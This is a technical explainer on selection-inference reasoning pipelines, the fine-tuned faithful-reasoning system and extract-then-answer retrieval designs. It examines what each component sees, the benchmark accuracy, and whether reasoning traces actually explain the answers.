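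After the first round, however, the context also includes sentences the model wrote. In round 2 of the Greg example, half of the evidence is the model's own generalisation. If a new fact is wrong, later rounds can select it as they would a sentence from the source text, so a reader has to trace each statement back to its origin.

The bAbI deduction task supports premise 4, that the answer depends on the content of the selection. Its texts contain statements such as "wolves are afraid of mice", so an answering step that relied on common knowledge about wolves would often have been wrong. Selection-inference answered every question correctly. Creswell and colleagues suggest that the 280-billion-parameter model may have scored lower than the smaller one under multiple-choice scoring because it relied more on prior knowledge of the world, though they did not test this.

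That support does not extend to questions the model can answer from its training. Creswell and colleagues also show traces for school science questions. One question is how long the Earth takes to go round the Sun. The first inference step produces the false statement that the Sun goes round the Earth in one solar year. The next selection adds that the Earth revolves around the Sun, and the answering step produces the correct statement. The model may have used the added sentence to correct the mistake, or it may have relied on its training.

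An inference can depend on its selection and still be invalid. In a ProofWriter trace from the fine-tuned version, the selector picked the rule that Erin is white if she is smart and rough, along with the facts that Erin is green and rough. The answering step concluded that Erin is white, although nothing in the selection established that she is smart. The conclusion was true only because of a rule the selector had left out, which makes all rough things white. The final answer was also correct, so checking answers alone would have missed the invalid step.

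Premise 5 remains open, since the selector receives the question and the entire context. In one bAbI example, Bernhard and Brian are white rhinos, Greg is a green rhino, and the question is what colour another rhino, Julius, is. The selector passed on only the statements about Julius and Greg, and the answering step inferred that Julius is green. Creswell and colleagues reasonably count it as an advantage that the reader can see which rhino the answer came from. But the selector had effectively chosen green over white before the answering step ran. The trace does not show why, and neither do the log-likelihoods, which only rank the statements.

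Some later work looks for such reasons inside the network. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the selection of premises and rules to particular attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Disabling these heads sharply reduced performance on ProofWriter and similar tests but only slightly reduced general knowledge. Such work could eventually show what a selector responds to, but it does not yet show whether a selector in a two-call pipeline determined the answer before choosing its evidence.

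### Re-tests and descendants

In *LogicTree*, He and Roy (2025) reran selection-inference on three much stronger models from 2024. They used 1,790 problems from five sets of logic puzzles and checked the proofs by hand, so a correct answer with a faulty argument did not count. The table gives the percentage of correct proofs. Cumulative Reasoning is a later method, derived from selection-inference, that adds a model call to check each new fact.

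| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 51.2 | 72.0 | 73.6 |
| Selection-inference | 55.8 | 70.4 | 70.6 |
| Cumulative Reasoning | 56.1 | 75.5 | 74.6 |
| LogicTree | 75.7 | 95.6 | 93.2 |

On average, selection-inference still helped the weakest model but did slightly worse than chain of thought with the other two. With GPT-4o, selection-inference led by 8.5 points on one set of puzzles about fictional characters and trailed by 5.5 on ProofWriter. It also averaged 17 model calls per problem with GPT-4o, while chain of thought needs one.

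He and Roy attribute the weak results to the loop. Each round starts from the whole list of statements and need not build on the previous conclusion, so the selector often picks facts that yield no conclusion or repeat an earlier one. The loop rarely produced new facts after about ten rounds. In an early example from the 2022 paper, the system derived "the lion is green" twice in a row and ran out of rounds one step short of the answer.

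The baselines have also improved. *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, a 2025 paper on logic benchmarks, reports that GPT-4o scored 56 per cent on ProofWriter with plain prompting and 67 per cent with chain of thought. Models trained to reason at length do better still. He and Roy's figures imply that about 88 per cent of the proofs produced by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025, were correct on their puzzles. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), which translates problems into formal logic, reaches the ceiling on ProofWriter even with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so that benchmark can no longer distinguish between good methods. The accuracy advantage of 2022 had disappeared by GPT-4o, and these results give no reason to expect it to return with the stronger models of 2026.

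Separating selection from inference can still help when the search is better organised. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) classes selection-inference and its fine-tuned successor as a separate family, "iterative reasoning with selection". LogicTree extends the same idea. It starts from one fact, selects the rules that might apply to it, looks for any missing facts, and draws at most one conclusion at a time. It stores every conclusion for later use, and a separate call checks whether the target statement has been settled.

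Only that checking call receives the statement, so LogicTree withholds the goal from its selectors as well as from its answering step. Without the goal, a selector has little opportunity to pick evidence for a favoured answer, so premise 5 has much better support here than in the 2022 design. He and Roy found no invented premises among LogicTree's errors, which they attribute to this restriction. Some information about the goal still guides the search, because ordinary code uses word overlap with the statement to decide which facts and rules to try first. The method also assumes that the source text is already a clean list of facts and rules, which few real documents are.

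*RCER* (2026), a system for answering questions from retrieved passages, takes the opposite approach. Its selector receives the question and all the candidate passages, writes an analysis of how the passages relate to each other, and then picks which to keep. The answering step receives the analysis and the chosen passages. The analysis preserves connections that the answering step might otherwise miss, but it also lets the selector pass on claims from unselected passages, or the answer itself, in its own words.

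## Fine-tuned selection-inference and the definition of a valid reasoning trace

In August 2022, three months after the prompted system, Antonia Creswell and Murray Shanahan described a fine-tuned successor in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*. Like the prompted system, it alternates between selecting statements and drawing an inference from them. It adds components for determining when to stop and for choosing between alternative traces, neither of which the prompted system could do. Creswell and Shanahan also define a valid trace and say that their system is guaranteed to produce valid traces "under certain assumptions".

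### Four definitions

The definitions build on one another.

1. A step is a selection (a set of statements) paired with an inference (a single statement).
2. A trace is a context (a set of statements) together with a sequence of steps.
3. A trace is connected if every selected statement comes from the context or is the inference of an earlier step.
4. A trace is valid if it is connected and every inference follows logically from its selection.

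With C for the context, and sₖ and iₖ for the selection and inference of step k, a trace is connected if, in every step,

$$\text{for every statement } u \in s_k:\quad u \in C \ \text{ or } \ u = i_j \ \text{ for some } j < k$$

In one of the paper's ProofWriter problems, the context has two rules: anything kind likes the cow, and if anything likes the cow, then the cow is kind. It also has four facts, including that the tiger is kind and that the cow is big. The question is whether the cow likes the cow. The system produced this trace and answered "true".

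| Step | Selection | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything kind likes the cow. The tiger is kind. | The tiger likes the cow. |
| 2 | If anything likes the cow, the cow is kind. The tiger likes the cow. | The cow is kind. |
| 3 | Anything kind likes the cow. The cow is kind. | The cow likes the cow. |

This trace is valid. Small changes would make it fail one definition or another.

| Definition | Change to the trace | Why it fails |
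|---|---|---|
| Step | "The cow is kind" appears without a selection. | A reader cannot check what the inference rests on. |
| Trace | The steps appear without the original rules and facts. | A reader cannot tell given statements from invented ones. |
| Connected | Step 1 selects "The bear is kind". | The context does not contain this, and no earlier step inferred it. |
| Connected | Step 3 comes before step 2. | It uses "The cow is kind" before any step has inferred it. |
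| Valid | Step 1 selects the first rule and "The cow is big", and infers "The cow likes the cow". | Both statements are in the context, but being big does not make the cow kind. |

An invalid trace can still give the right answer, as the last one would. If the system had stopped after step 1, the trace would be valid but would not answer the question. A valid trace can also rest on false statements, as when the Danube version of the Curie sentences leads to the Danube. More importantly, the definitions describe the text of a trace, not the process that produced it. A person could guess "true" and write out the three steps afterwards, and the trace would still be valid. Whether a trace shows how the system reached its answer depends on how the system's parts are connected.

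### The selector and the inference model

Each part is a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, fine-tuned on worked solutions from two datasets.

One dataset is ProofWriter, which Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) released in two versions. In the closed-world version, any statement without a proof counts as false, so a false answer often has no proof to learn from. In the open-world version, a statement without a proof counts as unknown, and rules can have negative conclusions such as "then it is not big". Creswell and Shanahan needed a proof for each problem, so they used open-world problems whose answers could be proved true or false.

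The other dataset comes from *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021), for which experts wrote 1,840 multi-step explanations of answers to school science questions. The explanations average 2.7 steps. Creswell and Shanahan turned this material into a multiple-choice dataset called EntailmentBankQA. In Task 1, the context contains only the facts needed for the answer, while Task 2 adds irrelevant facts.

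The selector receives the context with a label on each statement, such as "sent 3", and writes a line like "sent 4. We know that sent 2 and sent 1". Code keeps only the labels from this line and replaces them with the statements, so the selector cannot pass on a sentence of its own. The prompted system also prevented this, by scoring the existing statements.

The selector may still have inferred the conclusion. In the paper's sample training data for the selector, the target text continues past the labels to an inference such as "Therefore, the lion is nice". Code discards this inference, but the selector apparently learned to draw conclusions as well as choose evidence for them. On science questions, it also receives the answer options, so it could act as a dominant selector.

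As in the prompted system, the inference model receives only the selected statements and not the question. One of Creswell and Shanahan's baselines, EntailmentWriter, shows the danger of including the question. This earlier model writes a whole proof with the question available, and it was asked whether "The dog does not chase the dog" was true. For its last step, it selected the rule that anything nice chases the cow and the statement that the dog chases the cow, then inferred that the dog does not chase the dog. This conclusion repeats the question word for word but does not follow from the selected statements.

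### The halter

After each inference, another model, called the halter, decides whether to stop. For science questions it uses two prompts. The first contains the question and the latest inference, and asks whether the model knows the answer. If the halter outputs "no", the system runs another round. If it outputs "yes", a second prompt gives the same inference and the answer options, without the rest of the question, and asks which option is the closest match. If the halter has not stopped the process after a set number of rounds, the system answers "Unknown".

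The training data comes from the reference solutions. The halter learns to output "yes" after the final inference of a solution and "no" after the earlier ones.

For ProofWriter, the halter receives the inference and the question in a single prompt and replies "true", "false" or "unknown". Creswell and Shanahan argue that giving it the question is harmless. The dataset pairs every statement with its negation, so a model that had only the question would be right half the time.

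### The value function and the search

The selector samples its output, so repeated runs can produce different traces. A fourth model, the value function, helps choose between them. It receives the context, the question and the steps so far, and estimates the probability that the latest step is "correct". The score is the logarithm of that probability, so a score near zero means a probability near one.

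A "correct" step here must be logically sound and also lie on the shortest reference proof, which is a stricter requirement than the definition of validity sets. A sound step outside that proof counts as incorrect. To create incorrect examples, Creswell and Shanahan replaced one of the supporting statements with a random one from the context and had the inference model draw a conclusion from the altered set.

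The system then runs a beam search:

1. Generate P possible first steps and keep the B with the highest scores.
2. Generate P possible next steps for each of the B traces.
3. Score all B × P extended traces and keep the best B.
4. Repeat until every remaining trace has halted.

For example, if P were 5 and B were 2, the system would compare ten traces in each round after the first and discard eight.

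The next table lists what each part receives. "Options" are the answer options of the science questions.

| Part | Context | Question | Options | Steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | Yes | Yes | Yes | All earlier inferences |
| Inference model | No | No | No | Current selection only |
| Halter, first science prompt | No | Yes | Yes | Latest inference |
| Halter, second science prompt | No | No | Yes | Latest inference |
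| Halter, ProofWriter | No | Yes | – | Latest inference |
| Value function | Yes | Yes | Yes | All selections and inferences |

The inference model is the only part that works without any of the question. Creswell and Shanahan say that, of the systems they compare, only theirs produces answers that do not depend directly on the question. This does not fit the ProofWriter halter, which receives the question when it gives the answer. The claim is closer to the truth on science questions, though the halter still chooses from the answer options, which are part of what the user asked.

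### Accuracy

These are the main results, in per cent. In "Proof, then answer", a single model writes a whole proof and then the answer. In "Proof with halter", a single model also writes the proof, but the halter produces the answer.

| System | ProofWriter | Science, Task 1 | Science, Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter, then answer | 53.5 | 50.0 | 35.0 |
| Proof, then answer | 65.4 | 64.6 | 7.8 |
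| Proof with halter | 79.9 | 78.5 | 60.3 |
| Proof with halter and search | 85.4 | 82.9 | 76.2 |
| Selection-inference with halter | 78.3 | 72.4 | 55.9 |
| Selection-inference with halter and search | 88.1 | 83.2 | 72.9 |
| Reference proof with halter | 100 | 88.8 | 88.8 |

Separating selection from inference accounts for little of the improvement. Without search, the single proof-writing model beats selection-inference on all three tests. With search, selection-inference leads by 2.7 points on ProofWriter and trails by 3.3 on Task 2. The halter and the search contribute much more. On ProofWriter problems that need five steps, search raised selection-inference's accuracy from 38.4 to 63.4 per cent.

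The weak baselines also provide little evidence about what a single call can do. Tafjord and colleagues had already trained an 11-billion-parameter model to write the answer and the proof in one output, and it correctly answered 99.2 per cent of questions. They used an earlier, closed-world version of the data, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, the 65.4 per cent in the table probably reflects that baseline more than single calls in general.

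The system's ability to answer "Unknown" is useful to anyone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one, whether or not the trace explains the answer. When the system did give an answer, it was right nearly every time on the ProofWriter problems. On the science questions, it was right 87.5 per cent of the time in Task 1 and 83.7 per cent in Task 2.

Creswell and Shanahan also compared the traces with the reference proofs. On ProofWriter, the statements chosen by selection-inference overlapped most with those in the reference proofs. The two baselines that write their own answers did better on the intermediate conclusions, which suggests that they often reached the right conclusion from the wrong statements. The comparison ignores the order of the steps and leaves out problems answered "Unknown".

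### Invented facts

On the science questions, selection-inference used an invented fact in 1 per cent of Task 1 problems and in none of the Task 2 problems. An invented fact leaves the trace unconnected. Creswell and Shanahan suspect that the 1 per cent comes from badly formatted selector output, which code could filter out. The model that writes a proof and then an answer invented facts in 10 per cent of Task 1 problems and 60 per cent of Task 2 problems.

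EntailmentWriter also selects by label. It writes the entire proof in one call, yet it invented facts in only 3 and 0 per cent of problems. Selecting by label therefore seems to prevent invented selections, with or without a separate inference call. On ProofWriter, even the baselines that do not select by label rarely invented facts.

These figures do not cover facts that the inference model makes up. For a science question about why fanning makes a wood fire burn hotter, the selector chose two statements about fanning, oxygen and fire. From these, the inference model generated the claim that fanning increases "the amount of burning woodchips", though neither the context nor the question mentions woodchips. This claim was added to the context, and the selector chose it in two later steps. The final answer was wrong, but the trace still counts as connected because the definition allows a step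 to use any earlier inference, even a wrong one.

### Random contexts

Creswell and Shanahan tested in two ways whether the answer depends on the evidence, both times without the search. In the first test, they gave the system a Task 1 science question with the context of a different question. A system that relies on its context should then fail.

| System | Own context | Random context | Difference |
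|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-inference with halter | 72.4 | 9.4 | 63.0 |
| Proof, then answer | 64.6 | 30.0 | 34.6 |
| EntailmentWriter, then answer | 50.0 | 23.0 | 27.0 |

The baselines always have to answer, and guessing among four options would be right about 25 per cent of the time. Their scores of 30.0 and 23.0 per cent are close to that, so they are little evidence for Creswell and Shanahan's conclusion that the baselines can "cheat" by using knowledge in their weights.

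Selection-inference scored below chance because it could answer "Unknown". Its score of 9.4 per cent could come from answering a few questions correctly from memory, or from answering about 38 per cent of them at random and getting a quarter of those right. Either way, it usually answered "Unknown" when the evidence was irrelevant. This may be mostly due to the halter's first prompt, which places the inference next to the question and so makes an irrelevant one easy to detect. A context on the right topic containing a false fact, such as the Danube version, would be a harder test.

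### Rules without facts

In the second test, Creswell and Shanahan gave each system the rules needed for a ProofWriter proof but not the facts. No valid trace to the answer exists without facts for the rules to apply to.

| System | Complete context | Rules only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-inference with halter | 78.3 | 29.5 | 48.8 |
| Proof, then answer | 65.5 | 61.2 | 4.3 |
| EntailmentWriter, then answer | 53.5 | 53.4 | 0.1 |

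At first sight, 29.5 per cent looks like failure, which is the desired result here. But selection-inference answered "Unknown" on 69.7 per cent of the problems, so it gave an answer on only 30.3 per cent. Nearly all of those answers were right:

$$\frac{29.5}{100 - 69.7} = \frac{29.5}{30.3} \approx 97\%$$

The system was almost always correct on problems it had no valid way to solve, whereas guessing between true and false would have been right about half the time.

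This is probably because the rules give away the answer. Every problem in this test has a proof, and the last rule in that proof ends in the statement in question or its opposite. In one problem, the question is whether the bald eagle is kind, and the only rule is that if someone eats the bald eagle, then the bald eagle is not kind. The rule proves nothing without a fact that someone eats the eagle, but a model that only compares the rule's last few words with the question will still correctly answer "false". The test keeps only the rules that the proof needs, so there may be no other rule that leads to the opposite answer.

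Creswell and Shanahan suspect that the baselines take this shortcut, but they read the same results as evidence that their own system reliably uses its trace. The 97 per cent suggests that their system took the shortcut too. The inference model could state a rule's conclusion without checking its conditions, and the halter could then compare that conclusion with the question. Something similar happened in an ordinary run with the complete context. The rule was that anyone red and kind is smart, and the selector passed on "Gary is kind" twice. The inference model concluded that Gary is smart, and the system answered correctly, although nothing had established that he is red.

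This could also explain why the system answered only three in ten problems. Many rules end in "it" or "they", and the inference model does not receive the question, which would identify the animal or person to name. The paper includes no traces from the rules-only run, so this explanation remains a guess. An experimenter could test it by changing "not kind" to "kind" at the end of the last rule, while still leaving out the facts. If the answers also reversed, they would have come from the wording of the rules.

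Allowing only one of the systems to abstain also distorts the comparison. If selection-inference had tossed a coin whenever it answered "Unknown", its expected score on the rules alone would have been

$$29.5 + \frac{69.7}{2} \approx 64\%$$

which is higher than either baseline. With the complete context, the same treatment would raise its score to about 89 per cent, assuming that nearly all its misses there were "Unknown". The facts would then be worth about 25 points to selection-inference, half the published difference but still far more than to the baselines. EntailmentWriter was near chance even with the complete context, so it had almost no accuracy to lose.

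### How far the guarantee reaches

The guarantee follows almost directly from the definitions. Labels keep the trace connected, and a connected trace is valid if every inference is logically correct. The guarantee therefore assumes correct inferences, which are the hardest part to secure. Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge that they cannot ensure this and that their design only makes it more likely.

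On ProofWriter, the inference model reached the reference conclusion at least 99.9 per cent of the time when it received a valid selection. On the science questions, only 64 per cent of its inferences passed an automatic test of similarity to the reference sentence. That test can reject a correct inference that uses different words or accept a wrong one that looks similar, so the true rate could be higher or lower. The 64 per cent result does not show that the assumption holds outside artificial logic problems.

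Even on ProofWriter, the selector sometimes makes an invalid selection. The paper's appendix lists the ten traces that the value function scored highest, and three of them contain an invalid step. In one, the rule is that if something is green and needs the mouse, then the mouse eats the cow. The selector combined this rule with the facts that the dog is green and that the bald eagle needs the mouse. The rule requires both to be true of the same animal, but the inference model still concluded that the mouse eats the cow. The other two invalid steps make the same kind of mistake. All ten answers were correct. The conclusions of the invalid steps were also correct, but the reference proofs reached them through different steps.

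The value function scored these traces as almost certainly correct. Four of the five traces with the lowest scores match the reference proof exactly, and one of them is the cow trace at the start of this section. Its score of −10.9 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 50,000, assuming natural logarithms. These examples show that a high score does not prove that a trace is valid. They come from the extremes of the ranking, so they do not give an overall error rate, and the search did improve accuracy.

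The guarantee also covers only the steps of the trace. The halter's choice of an option is not a step, and nothing requires it to follow from the last inference. One science question asks which type of air mass forms over the ocean near the equator, with options that combine moist or dry with warm or cool. The last inference was that the air mass would be warm, which fits two of the options, and the halter chose "moist and warm". The context stated that ocean air is humid, but the halter does not receive the context, so it must have guessed or relied on an association between the ocean and moisture learned in training. In another case, the system validly concluded that wave energy and tidal energy are both renewable, but the halter answered "Wave energy is renewable", which was not one of the options.

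Later work also casts doubt on the claim that the second prompt keeps the halter from relying on its weights. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models the answer options without the questions. The models did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, ran a similar test on 12 newer models. The datasets included ARC, the school science questions from which EntailmentBankQA derives. All 12 models beat chance, and GPT-5 chose correctly 55.7 per cent of the time. Six of the models also had "I don't know" as an extra option in another version of the test, and they still scored between 41 and 51 per cent on ARC.

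Some of these models seemed to reconstruct the missing question. When a model's written reasoning guessed at the question, the guess matched the original ARC question in meaning 83 per cent of the time if the model's answer was right and 9 per cent if it was wrong. The 7-billion-parameter halter of 2022 may have been much worse at this. But a developer who rebuilt the system with a current model could not assume that leaving out the question makes the halter rely on the inference. Running the second prompt with an unrelated inference would measure how often the halter finds the right option anyway.

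The value function raises a different problem because it acts as a second selector. It receives the context, the question and the answer options, and selects which trace the reader gets. In the Curie example, one candidate trace might conclude that she was born on the Vistula and another that she moved to a city on the Seine. If the value function had in effect already computed an answer, it could keep the trace that supports that answer and discard the other. It cannot write anything into the trace, but its choice among ten candidates could carry enough information to determine which of four answer options the system gives.

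The value function's training could encourage this behaviour, because the "correct" examples come from proofs of the right answer, and recognising that answer would help it to score steps. However, a value function trained only on the science questions was almost as accurate on ProofWriter as one trained on ProofWriter itself (88.0 against 88.1 per cent). It must therefore have learned something about steps in general, not only cues to the answers in one dataset. Keeping the discarded traces and their answers would let a developer see how often the value function's choice decided the result.

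## What the answering model can see in extract-then-answer systems

The selector in Creswell and Shanahan's system chose among short, labelled statements, and code copied its choices into the next prompt. Systems that answer questions about ordinary documents are usually less strict. In many of them, a search program fetches passages on the topic (retrieval-augmented generation), and a language model then extracts the useful parts. Their developers mostly want shorter prompts and less distracting text. Whether the extract also explains the answer depends on what else the answering step receives.

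### Four designs

The table sorts these systems by what the model has available when it produces the answer.

| Design | Available when the model answers | Route from the document around the selected sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Quote and answer in one call | Question, whole document, quotes | The document itself |
| Quotes to a separate call | Question, quotes | None |
| Summary to a separate call | Question, summary | Anything the selector writes into the summary |
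| Answer first, quotes afterwards | Question, whole document | The document itself |

The selected quotes are a full bottleneck only when the system passes them to a separate call. Suppose that, for a question about Ilsa Torvane's birthplace, the selector wrongly chooses "Ilsa Torvane moved to Brask in 1891" and "Brask lies on the Ommel". A separate call given these two sentences cannot reply "the Tessarin", because that name is invented and does not appear in its prompt.

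If one call both extracts the quotes and answers the question, the sentences about Quendry and the Tessarin are still in the prompt. The model can quote the sentences about Brask and still answer "the Tessarin", so a correct answer may not depend on the quotes beside it. Quotes generated after the answer cannot have influenced it, which is one source of unfaithful citations.

A summary keeps the document out of the second prompt, but the selector can add its own claims, true or false. If it wrote "Ilsa Torvane's birthplace lies on the Tessarin", the answering step would only have to copy the answer. A reader could not tell from the summary which sentences in the document it was based on, or whether the document supports it.

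Telling a model to answer from extracted sentences does not stop it from seeing the passages they came from. *Aligning Extraction and Generation for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) includes a prompt that asks for the essential sentences and then for an answer based on them, or "No Answer" if there are none. Both steps happen in one call, so the model can still see the passages while it writes the answer.

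Blocking the model's attention to the document after it writes the quotes may not create the bottleneck within a single call. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that the model's internal representations of the quoted words have already absorbed information from the text before them, so that information can still leak through. They prevent this by deleting the document from the input and having the model process the remaining text from scratch, which amounts to a separate call.

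### Quoting with the whole document available

Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, compared several of these designs on 300 items from each of five datasets in which people had marked the evidence. They tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old models. Most prompts included two worked examples for each possible label. The last two columns show how often, in per cent, a model asked to quote before answering returned no quote that matched the document.

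| Dataset | Task | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | Is this answer about a short passage true? | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| SciFact | Does a research abstract support a claim, contradict it or give no information? | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| WikiAttack | Is a Wikipedia comment a personal attack? | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not change an outcome? | 40.3 | 25.0 |
| HealthFC | Does a review or trial support a health claim? | 15.3 | 0.3 |

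Elbakian and Carton used a different version, GPT-4 Turbo, for the two datasets with long documents, and they attribute its high failure rates to it being a weaker model. But they used the same version of Gemini for every dataset, and it also failed on a quarter of the Evidence Inference articles, so the length of the articles is probably part of the cause.

The next table gives GPT-4's accuracy in per cent. In the last column, the prompt contained the human-marked evidence without the rest of the document. This is the separate-call design, except that people, not a model, selected the evidence.

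| Dataset | No quotes | Answer, then quotes | Quotes, then answer | Marked evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 89.3 | 89.7 | 86.1 | 82.7 |
| SciFact | 84.3 | 87.0 | 83.3 | 90.7 |
| WikiAttack | 77.7 | 79.0 | 74.3 | 91.7 |
| Evidence Inference | 80.9 | 87.0 | 88.8 | 92.0 |
| HealthFC | 73.3 | 83.5 | 78.3 | 85.0 |

The paper's results only partly support its introduction's claim that the order of quoting and answering does not matter. Gemini's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders, but GPT-4 was significantly more accurate on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC when it answered first. Quoting first therefore gave GPT-4 no general advantage, although this does not prove that the quotes had no effect on its answers.

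Elbakian and Carton also report that having to quote improved accuracy on the two datasets with long documents, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. By their counts, the 88.8 per cent accuracy on Evidence Inference covers only the 179 articles for which GPT-4 produced a valid quote. It was right on 159 of them, which is 53 per cent of the full 300. The articles it could not quote from may also have been harder to answer.

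On every dataset except MultiRC, both models did better with only the marked evidence than with the whole document and no quotes. In MultiRC, sentences probably lost meaning without their surroundings. Part of the gain on the other datasets may come from which examples had marked evidence. In WikiAttack, people marked evidence only in comments that were attacks, so an empty extract reveals that the comment is not an attack. SciFact has the same problem with abstracts that give no information about the claim.

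Elbakian and Carton mainly wanted to know whether a model's quotes tend to be wrong when its answer is wrong. They scored the quotes by F1, which combines precision (the share of the quoted text that people had marked) with recall (the share of the marked text that the model quoted). On SciFact, GPT-4's quotes averaged 0.76 when its answer was right and 0.11 when it was wrong. On WikiAttack, the averages were 0.85 and 0.15. Gemini showed similar gaps on these two datasets. On the other three, GPT-4's gaps were much smaller and Gemini had almost none.

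Only the two datasets with large gaps include items with no marked evidence. If a model wrongly calls a harmless comment an attack and quotes from it, the F1 score is automatically zero. On its WikiAttack errors, GPT-4 had a precision of 0.18 but a recall of 0.92, as one would expect if most errors involved comments with no marked evidence and recall counted as complete for them. A wrong quote may still be a useful warning to a reader, but the size of the gap partly reflects how people labelled the data.

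For each wrong answer, Elbakian and Carton also checked whether the model had found the marked evidence and whether it answered correctly when the prompt supplied that evidence. On HealthFC, GPT-4 had missed the evidence in 40 of its 55 errors but answered correctly when given it. On MultiRC, its most common error (17 of 41) was to quote the right evidence but still answer wrongly, even when the prompt pointed that evidence out.

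Missing the marked evidence often made no difference to the answer. GPT-4 missed it in 150 HealthFC cases, and in 97 of these it answered correctly both when the prompt supplied the evidence and when the experimenters deleted it from the document. Elbakian and Carton conclude that the documents contained other usable evidence. This is plausible because medical reviews repeat their findings, but GPT-4 may also have known the answers from training. The experiment didn't test for this, since no condition left out the whole document.

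Elbakian and Carton wanted to know whether checking a model's quotes helps a person catch wrong answers, which is useful even if the model did not base its answers on the quotes. They do not claim to have measured faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, and they accept that quotes a model produces alongside its answer are not faithful in that sense.

### Keeping the quotes verbatim

Models sometimes misquote, so a system that depends on exact quotes needs code to ensure that they match the source. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (Amar, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this.

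The simplest method is to number the sentences, ask the model for the numbers of the relevant ones, and have code copy the text, as in the Curie pipeline. This works only for whole sentences. To select phrases, a developer can ask the model to repeat the entire document with markers around the chosen parts, but this takes a lot of compute for long documents.

Another approach lets the model write out its quotes and then searches for them in the document. If there is no exact match, Amar and colleagues look for the stretch of text that would match with the fewest words inserted, deleted or replaced. They accept a difference of up to 15 per cent of the quote's length, with a maximum of ten words, and discard the quote if nothing is close enough. A 20-word quote can therefore differ from the source by up to three words, but a five-word quote must match exactly.

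If the model drops the word "not" when copying the source, it can reverse the meaning. The method restores the missing word by replacing the model's version with the matching source text. A developer who uses the match only as a check and keeps the model's wording would pass on the error.

Constrained decoding prevents misquotation while the model is writing. At each step, the software blocks every word that would not continue some stretch of the source text. After "Warsaw lies on the", the only permitted continuation in the Danube version is "Danube", however probable the weights make "Vistula". Amar and colleagues cite *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), by Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, as a system that uses this technique. The system selects passages first and gives them to a later writing step, which makes it easier to trace the output to its source. Constrained decoding requires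 control over how the model chooses each word, which Amar and colleagues note is unavailable to developers who use a model through a company's interface.

Even a verbatim quote can mislead a reader or an answering step that does not have its context.

### Extractors built from prompts and labels

A developer can build an extractor by prompting a model, fine-tuning one on examples of good evidence, or training one on whether its extracts lead to correct answers. Amar and colleagues compared the first two approaches on a benchmark of six selection tasks, including finding sentences in medical abstracts that support or refute a claim and picking out evidence for a debate argument. They scored each model by how closely the words it selected matched those people had selected, using an F1 score from 0 to 100.

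The best prompted model, a 2024 version of GPT-4 with two worked examples, averaged 52.2. Claude 3 Opus reached 47.4 and the small Llama-3 8B reached 41.9. People also disagree about what to select, so these scores are less poor than they sound. On the four tasks with published figures, annotator agreement was between 0.64 and 0.72, where 1 is perfect. The benchmark has no results for 2026 models, which may do much better.

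Fine-tuning on labels for the same task greatly improved performance, raising Llama-3 8B's score on the medical abstracts from 47.5 to 66.0, above GPT-4's 58.6. When Amar and colleagues trained the model only on the benchmark's other tasks, its average score fell from 41.9 to 29.8. They then had three large models label about 12,500 varied examples for about $550. Training on all the text that any of the three had selected raised the average from 41.9 to 45.7.

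The models also selected too little when both the document set and the required selection were long. Processing one document at a time substantially improved results on two of the four multi-document tasks and slightly worsened them on another. It would be risky for questions that need several steps. If "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Warsaw lies on the Vistula" were in separate documents, a model given only the second document would have nothing in the text to indicate that Warsaw mattered.

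Developers can also produce labels with a rule. FILCO, an extractor from 2023, learned partly from text that a program selected because it contained the correct answer. In the Curie example, this rule would select "Warsaw lies on the Vistula" but omit the sentence saying she was born there.

### SEER: scoring extracts by their effect on the answer

*SEER* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaced such rules with a comparison of the model's own extracts. Its extractor, Llama2-7B-Chat (2023), produces ten extracts from the retrieved passages for each training question. The system then removes near-duplicates and gives each remaining extract three scores.

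- **Faithfulness:** a separate model estimates how far the passages support the extract.
- **Helpfulness:** another model, Flan-T5-XL, measures how much the extract raises the probability of the correct answer.
- **Conciseness:** the system measures how similar the extract is in meaning to a single sentence that states the answer.

With q for the question, e for the extract and a for the correct answer, the helpfulness score is

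$$s_h = \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p(a \mid q, e)}{p(a \mid q)}\right) = \frac{p(a \mid q, e)}{p(a \mid q, e) + p(a \mid q)}$$

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The second form follows from the definition of σ and makes the score easier to interpret. An extract that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that raises the probability of the right answer from 1 to 90 per cent scores 0.99. But if Flan-T5-XL already gives the right answer a probability of 90 per cent, an extract that raises it to 99 per cent scores only 0.52. For a question like the one about Curie, the right sentences would therefore score barely higher than irrelevant ones.

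SEER combines the three scores, giving more weight to those that vary most relative to their average. It then trains the extractor to prefer higher-scoring extracts, with extra weight on pairs of extracts that are far apart near the top of the ranking.

On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, Llama2 answered 45.5 per cent correctly with SEER's extracts, which averaged 95 tokens, and 43.8 per cent with the full passages, which averaged 804. With neither, it scored 27.0 per cent. On TriviaQA, it scored 67.1 per cent with the extracts and 49.0 per cent without passages, so it did not need the evidence for many of its correct answers.

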